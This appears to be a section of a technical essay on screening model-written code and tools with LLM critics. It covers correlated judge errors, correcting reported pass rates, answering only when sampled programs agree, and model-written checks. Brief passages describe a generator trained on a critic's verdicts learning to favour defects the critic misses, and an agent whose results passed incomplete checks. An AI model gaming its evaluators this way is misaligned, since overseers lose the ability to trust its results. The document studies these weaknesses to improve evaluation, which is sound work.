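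Using different models as critics helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that they always err together, and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

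```
effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)
```

The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.)

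Critics of code seem to have a similar problem. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged 3,241 solutions to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems without running them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.28, which by Kohli's formula makes the seven votes worth about 2.6 independent ones. The majority verdict was wrong on 569 solutions, and on 370 of those at least five of the seven critics agreed on the wrong verdict. Even a large majority therefore doesn't guarantee that a solution is safe to use without a test.

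Shared training might explain some of the errors that judges have in common, but using a different kind of judge may not remove them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge and finds correlated errors across the two types. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is shared training, unstated conventions in the rubric or overly literal reading.

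In screening, the worst case is a critic that makes the same mistake as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

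A critic that compares code with the solution it would have written could miss a bug if it would have made the same mistake. Direct measurements of this effect for code are hard to find, and the CodeJudgeBench results don't isolate it.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

A critic's errors also distort any pass rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It uses sensitivity, the share of correct code that the critic accepts, and specificity, the share of defective code that it rejects. The observed pass rate combines right and wrong acceptances:

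```
observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)
```

Solving for the true rate gives:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)
```

The critic above has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.77. If it accepts 53.5% of submissions, the true rate of acceptable submissions is (0.535 + 0.77 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.305 / 0.61 = 0.50.

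The critic's raw acceptance rate overstates the share of correct submissions when that share is below 59% and understates it above that. It also understates differences in correctness. If a generator improves from 50% to 60% correct, the raw rate rises by only 6.1 points.

The corrected rate can still be imprecise. If a team estimated sensitivity from 100 labelled correct functions and specificity from 100 labelled defective ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%, even with unlimited verdicts from the critic. Labelling 200 randomly chosen submissions and ignoring the critic would give a narrower interval, about 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the critic is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot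 Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met this condition.

With the correction, a team can reuse the same labelled functions on later batches even if the base rate changes, as long as the critic's two error rates stay the same.

That condition often fails when the error rates come from other data. Suppose the new batch is still 50% correct, but its defects are subtler and the critic accepts half of the defective code, as GPT-4-turbo did with wrong Java functions from real projects. The critic then accepts 67% of the batch. Correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.77 gives an estimate of 72% correct, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 67%. The defective share of accepted code is 37%, rather than the 21% implied by the old specificity.

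Kim and colleagues therefore advise measuring error rates separately for each pair of generator and judge. If a generator learns from a critic's verdicts, these rates need to be measured again as it changes, because training may favour the defects that the critic misses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on outputs that the trained generator can produce, since judges from different providers don't necessarily fail independently. If the critic in the example accepted only 20% of a large batch, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −5%, which would mean that at least one of the assumed error rates was wrong.

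### Answering only when programs agree

A system can also decline to answer. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes a system that does this when too few of its generated programs agree. A model writes many programs for the same task, along with test inputs but no expected outputs. The system runs every program on every input and groups programs whose outputs match on all of them. If the largest group contains a big enough share of the programs, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it returns nothing.

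For the `median` task, 60 of 100 programs might average the two middle values of an even-length list, 30 might return the upper one and 10 the lower one. The input [1, 2, 3, 4] separates them into these three groups, so the system's confidence is 60%. If the model wrote only odd-length inputs, all 100 programs would fall into one group and the confidence would be 100%.

The main test used 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each competition problem in LiveCodeBench. About 65% of the individual programs were wrong. The system answered 36.8% of the tasks with a threshold chosen to keep errors at 2%, and 15.6% with a stricter threshold, at which it made no errors. Both figures leave out seven tasks that the method can't handle because they have more than one valid output.

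The fall from 65% to 2% comes largely from declining to answer tasks on which the programs disagree. This is useful because the system still returned about as many correct answers as an average single attempt (35%), with hardly any wrong ones. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only about 33 tasks. A true error rate of 8% would produce no errors in that many tasks about 6% of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same tasks, which makes zero errors more likely.

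The method did less well with GPT-4.1. When the threshold was set so that the system answered 66.5% of tasks correctly, matching the model's average accuracy, it answered another 9.5% incorrectly.

Correlated errors limit this method as well. Ravuri and Amarasinghe derive a bound on false acceptance that shrinks exponentially as the number of programs grows, but it covers only the risk of overestimating how common a behaviour is. If most of the model's programs share a misreading, more samples will repeat it. On HumanEval, the four wrong answers above the threshold all came from misread descriptions, and adding one clarifying sentence to each description fixed them. Mixing models may help, since two models are less likely to share a misreading.

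To screen an existing tool, a developer could sample other implementations from its description and check whether the tool's behavior matches the most common behavior among them. That would take many model calls per tool, but it might be worth it for a tool that later tasks will use often.

### Executable checks written by a model

Agreement between programs doesn't require anyone to know the right output. A more direct approach is to have a model write a program that checks the result. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work with files and databases. Each task asks for a particular final state, such as a copy of a folder structure with placeholder files in certain places. A model reads the task and creates example states that are right, wrong or nearly right. It then writes a check and revises it until the check classifies those examples well enough.

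The model produced 30 checks and 141 example states for 30 file tasks. Its checks agreed with the benchmark's hand-written checks on all 141 states. This is weak evidence about new cases, because the same model family wrote both the examples and the checks. Li and colleagues therefore also tried the checks on 122 different final states that agents produced later.

| | Benchmark accepts | Benchmark rejects |
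|---|---|---|
| Model-written check accepts | 41 | 3 |
| Model-written check rejects | 6 | 72 |

The checks accepted 3 of 75 defective states (4%) and rejected 6 of 47 correct ones (13%). Of the 44 states they accepted, 7% were defective. The sample isn't random, since it includes only the state that each check scored highest in each round of search. The states are also the results of agents' work, so the rates don't apply directly to tools.

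All three false acceptances came from GLM-5.2, the weaker of the two agents. After it made repeated attempts guided by the checks, they accepted 21 of its final states, of which 18 were correct and three (14%) were defective. One folder task required placeholders in eight empty directories, but the check listed only five, and the agent's result omitted the other three. A critic comparing the check with the task might have noticed the missing directories.

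The system repaired all three faulty checks by comparing the accepted state with one that a stronger agent had produced. But it relied on the benchmark's own check to identify which ones were faulty. Flagging every disagreement between the two agents would also have caught all three, but it would have wrongly flagged 10 of the 18 correct states.

Model-written checks also depend on how much of a task's result is observable. The system built checks for 18 of 21 database tasks. For the other three, too little of the result was visible to judge success. The 18 checks agreed with the benchmark on 115 of 120 example states.

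### When reading is the only option

These limits are one reason to use critics that don't run code. A tool that sends payments or deletes records may be unsafe to run on real data, and a realistic imitation of the service it uses may be expensive or unavailable. Malicious code may escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. Some tools have effects that no check can observe. In these cases a critic's verdict is still evidence, and when the base rate is high, it may be enough to accept a low-risk tool.

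Where tests are possible, there is a good argument for using the critic to select what to test, then deciding what to use based on the test results. Shu compared three ways of judging the same 3,241 solutions.

| Method | Accuracy | Solutions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven critics, no tests | 82.4% | 0% |
| Critics, with a test deciding every 4–3 split | 85.6% | 16.2% |
| Tests alone | 87.6% | 100% |

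Testing only the close votes gained more than half of the possible improvement with about a sixth of the tests. In one close vote, four critics rejected a correct formula for counting numbers that start or end with 1, one of them relying on its own mistaken derivation. The tests overturned the verdict.

The comparison favours tests, because each one ran about a fifth of the test suite that decided whether a solution was correct. Such a test can't reject a solution that the full suite accepts, whereas a test written by a model can. Still, testing everything gave the best accuracy, and close votes were a poor guide to where most of the errors were. *JuryProbe* (2026), which deals with factual claims, looks for cases where judges may share a blind spot as well as cases where they disagree, and checks high-risk acceptances against outside evidence. A developer could similarly test every tool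 that can cause serious harm, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample would also supply up-to-date error rates.

The best choice depends on the value of each outcome as well as its probability. Suppose using a correct tool is worth 1, using a defective one is worth −4, and a test subtracts 0.2 and is always accurate. The table shows the best action after each verdict from the critic at the start of this section, with the action's average value in brackets.

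| Correct before screening | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Use without testing (0.85) | Test (0.45) |
| 50% | Test (0.59) | Discard (0) |
| 10% | Test (0.09) | Discard (0) |

The developer should test the submissions the critic rejects when most submissions are correct, and the ones it accepts otherwise. The argument that only tests should decide what gets used does not hold for the first row, because testing the accepted tools would cost more than the few remaining defects, but a test costing 0.1 would be barely worthwhile.

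If nobody can run the code, using an accepted tool still has an average value of 0.85 in the first row, but the value is negative in the other two (−0.07 and −2.56). A modest reduction in harm would change the decision in the middle row. For example, if the developer let the tool read files but not change them, and this reduced a defect's harm from 4 to 3, using an accepted tool would have an average value of 0.14.
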